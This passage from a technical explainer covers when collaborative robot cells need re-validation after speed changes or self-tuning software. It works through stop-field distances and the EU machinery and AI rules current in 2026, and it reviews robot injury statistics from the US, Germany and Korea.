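| Heavier payload | Yes | Yes | If the arm takes longer to stop |
| New gripper | If it is heavier | Yes | If it reaches farther |
| Sensor moved | If the response time could change | No | Yes |
| Retrained policy | Unless tested limits cover every motion | Unless tested limits cover every motion | Unless tested limits cover every motion |

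Every change also requires revisiting the risk assessment, at least to decide which tests to repeat. Shortening a pause or swapping two tasks may not require new force or stopping tests, but the engineer should still compare the logged gaps and interventions from before and after the change.

### Software that keeps tuning itself

A one-time approval is sound only if the cell keeps running the motion that passed. Suppose software raises the example arm's top speed by 1% every night, starting from 1.0 m/s. The first increase adds about 1 cm to the required separation distance, and hardly anyone would repeat a test for that. After 41 nights, the arm would run at 1.5 m/s and need 0.65 m more separation than at the start.

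A retrained policy can change more suddenly, and might take a new path past the worker's elbow even though every setting stays the same. If the policy were retrained every night, Umbreit's rule would require new force measurements every morning. The clamping test by Thumm and colleagues used 100 impacts, which would take more than three hours at two minutes per impact.

Testing a sample of motions also becomes less reliable when software optimises for speed. If engineers measured the force at ten points and the arm moves quickly between them, an optimiser will tend to use those quick stretches more, so the cell may spend more time in motions that nobody tested.

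The practical solution is to approve limits that hold for any motion the software might choose, and to enforce them with safety-rated functions that the software cannot alter. The software can then adjust the robot's motion freely within those limits. In a cell that allows contact, the limits must set a lower speed wherever a hand could get caught.

### Taking the example cell from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s

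Suppose the example cell uses a fixed stop field of 1.48 m, which is correct for an arm speed of 1.0 m/s, and a production engineer wants to run the arm at 1.5 m/s. Each move would take 1.4 s instead of 1.6 s. With two moves and 4 s of gripping and releasing per part, the robot's cycle would fall from 7.2 to 6.8 s. Output would rise from 500 to 529 parts an hour if the robot sets the pace, but would not change if the worker does.

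The required gap would grow to 2.13 m. If the engineer raised the speed but left the field unchanged, a person walking in at 1.6 m/s would meet an arm still moving at about 0.5 m/s. If hand reach and measurement errors took up the whole allowance, the arm would be moving at about 0.8 m/s.

The safety-rated speed limit, a setting that is easy to overlook, determines whether anything prevents this edit. If the integrator set it to 1.0 m/s, the arm would stop as soon as it exceeded that speed. But the new program would run without an alarm if the integrator sized the field for 1.0 m/s and left the limit at 1.5 m/s.

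**Fixed outer limits.** The plant can keep the limit at 1.0 m/s and let the engineer or the software look for time savings elsewhere, such as in gripping, waiting and task order. This is the simplest option for software that keeps tuning itself. The plant gives up the 0.2 s saving per move, which is little in a cell that loses more time to slowdowns and waiting.

To re-approve the cell at 1.5 m/s, the engineer can measure the stop at that speed, enlarge the field, repeat the walk test and update the record. If the larger field includes a walkway and each passer-by delays the arm by 2.6 s, about one person every 45 s would cancel all the time saved. Keeping the old field would require the arm to brake at 4.6 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s², and few arms are likely to be able to brake that hard with a heavy part.

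When first validating the cell, the integrator can test several speeds, each with its own protective field, and let the plant switch between them later.

| Speed limit | Stop field | Time for the 1.2 m move |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.48 m | 1.60 s |
| 1.25 m/s | 1.79 m | 1.46 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.13 m | 1.40 s |

Each step up in speed adds about a third of a metre to the field, but the first saves 0.14 s and the second only 0.06 s. A speed of 1.25 m/s therefore brings most of the benefit for half the added floor space, which a plant would miss if it compared only the lowest and highest speeds.

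The safety controller has to change the speed limit and the field together. When the arm slows down, the field may shrink only after the controller has confirmed the lower speed, so the integrator should test the switching as well as the three settings. This takes more work at the start, but it is probably the best of the three answers for a plant that expects to retune its cell. It also lets software choose the speed without choosing an untested combination of speed and field.

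### Standards and law in December 2026

The current international standard is ISO 10218:2025. The Association for Advancing Automation began selling the first two parts of the American version, R15.06-2025, in September 2025. A third part followed, and ANSI, the American standards institute, lists 29 October 2025 as the publication date of the complete document. The third part covers safe operation and risk assessment by the firms that use robot cells, which often change the speed themselves. ANSI states in its shop that the 2012 edition "will be withdrawn" but gives no date, so a plant still working to that edition should not count on a fixed grace period.

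In the European Union, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says there is no transitional phase in which a manufacturer may choose between them. A declaration of conformity can refer to both if the machine meets both, which helps when a cell might be finished before or after the changeover.

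#### When a speed change makes a new machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after the machine entered service, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also call for new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a modification when retuning a cell takes on the manufacturer's duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) stresses that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

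Raising the example arm to 1.5 m/s is a digital change that increases an existing risk. If the existing scanner can cover the larger field, the change probably does not meet the definition, because it adds no protective device. If the plant has to connect a second scanner to the safety controller, the change probably does meet it. The question does not arise if the integrator validated a range in advance that includes the new speed, since the manufacturer then foresaw the change. In every case, the employer still has its ordinary duty to keep the cell safe.

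#### Learned safety functions

The Regulation also has stricter rules for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Parliament's summary lists them among six categories for which an outside body must assess conformity. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), one route for this assessment starts with an EU type-examination, in which that body examines the design.

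A learned policy that only moves the arm, under a conventional safety layer, would not normally count as a safety component. A network that locates people for SSM would count, at least if it keeps learning in use. It is less clear whether such a network would count if it stops learning before installation.

The Regulation addresses self-tuning by requiring the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. In practice, this is a legal version of the fixed outer limits.

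#### The overlap with the AI Act

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Those rules were also due to apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. According to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, these requirements must apply from 2 August 2028.

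Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety functions in machines without equivalent AI-specific duties for two years. The objection is fair about training data and model documentation, but too strong if it suggests a complete gap, because the rules on self-evolving safety components apply from January 2027. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that manufacturers can meanwhile use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show conformity. Only one of these, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

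The amendment also clarifies which AI counts as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that AI counts if its failure could endanger people, but not if it only optimises performance. Cycle-time software could fall into either category. A bad output from the optimiser could crush a hand if the optimiser alone slows the arm near the fixture, but it only wastes time if safety-rated functions limit the arm's speed there.

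### Injury records

Records of robot injuries mostly describe conventional industrial robots and contain little about software. In the United States, employers under federal jurisdiction must report injuries that lead to hospitalisation, amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in those reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23. The paper recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, which supports testing sensors with a hand as well as a whole body.

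That is about ten accidents a year. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) gives a total of 9,034 severe-injury reports of all kinds for 2024, from a system that covers about half of US workers. Robots therefore account for roughly one report in a thousand. These reports would not include a bruise from a force-limited arm.

Compensation claims include milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than seven days off work.

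| Event | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Struck by an object or equipment | 28% |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 21% |
| Struck against an object or equipment | 15% |
| Caught in or compressed by equipment or objects | 13% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 11% |

In the study, reviewers classed 75.7% of the claims as collaborative, based on accounts of one to three sentences. They applied the label if the person was working with the robot on a task such as assembly, material handling or welding. Many of these robots were probably conventional rather than force-limited, because force-limited arms were rare for much of the period and welders were the largest occupational group. At least 19% of the claims involved a robot without power, which rules out fast motion as the cause in those cases.

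Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The data also omit most very large employers, which insure themselves, and the final year was the first year of the pandemic.

Deaths are rarer and often happen outside normal production. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports 41 deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. A robot struck the worker in 78% of the cases, often during maintenance. Faster production cycles cannot explain deaths during maintenance, although an unexpected restart at a higher speed would leave the worker less time to escape.

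In Germany, by contrast, 77% of the 52 severe accidents at industrial robot systems that Umbreit analysed from 2009 to 2016 happened during production or while someone dealt with a fault, and 10% happened during maintenance or cleaning. Because the first category combines normal running with clearing faults, it doesn't show how many people were hurt while working beside a robot as intended. In Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents to operators between 2009 and 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

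European data on collaborative robots cover exposure better than injury. OSHwiki, the EU safety agency's online encyclopedia, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry said their workplace used such robots, but there seems to be no Europe-wide count of the injuries they cause. IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* summarises a broader study, which found that increased robot adoption in European industries was associated with about 3.2% lower injury rates and 4.3% lower death rates. That study covers all industrial robots, most of which replace people in dangerous work or run behind fences, so it is weak evidence that a robot arm can safely move faster beside a worker.

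#### Why a tuning injury would be hard to find

The Ohio study traces no injury to a speed increase or a learned policy, and no such injury appears in the main findings of the other analyses. This is weak evidence that such injuries are rare. Suresh and colleagues coded whether the robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but not its speed, its software or any recent change. In 55% of the accounts, there was too little detail to tell even whether the robot was caged. If speed tuning had caused one in fifty of the 77 severe accidents, there would be only one or two cases, and they could be identified only if whoever wrote the report knew about the change and thought it worth mentioning.

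There is also no standard system for classifying robot-related injuries, so researchers search the accounts for words such as "robot" and "cobot". NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US institute for occupational safety research, says that such a system would help to identify cases. Injury records leave out near misses and don't give an injury rate per hour worked beside a robot.

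Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. To connect an injury with tuning, an investigator would also need the program version, the safety checksum, the date and content of the last change, and the arm's speed and distance from the worker in the seconds before contact. A plant that keeps its validation record up to date and logs the arm's motion can supply all of these.
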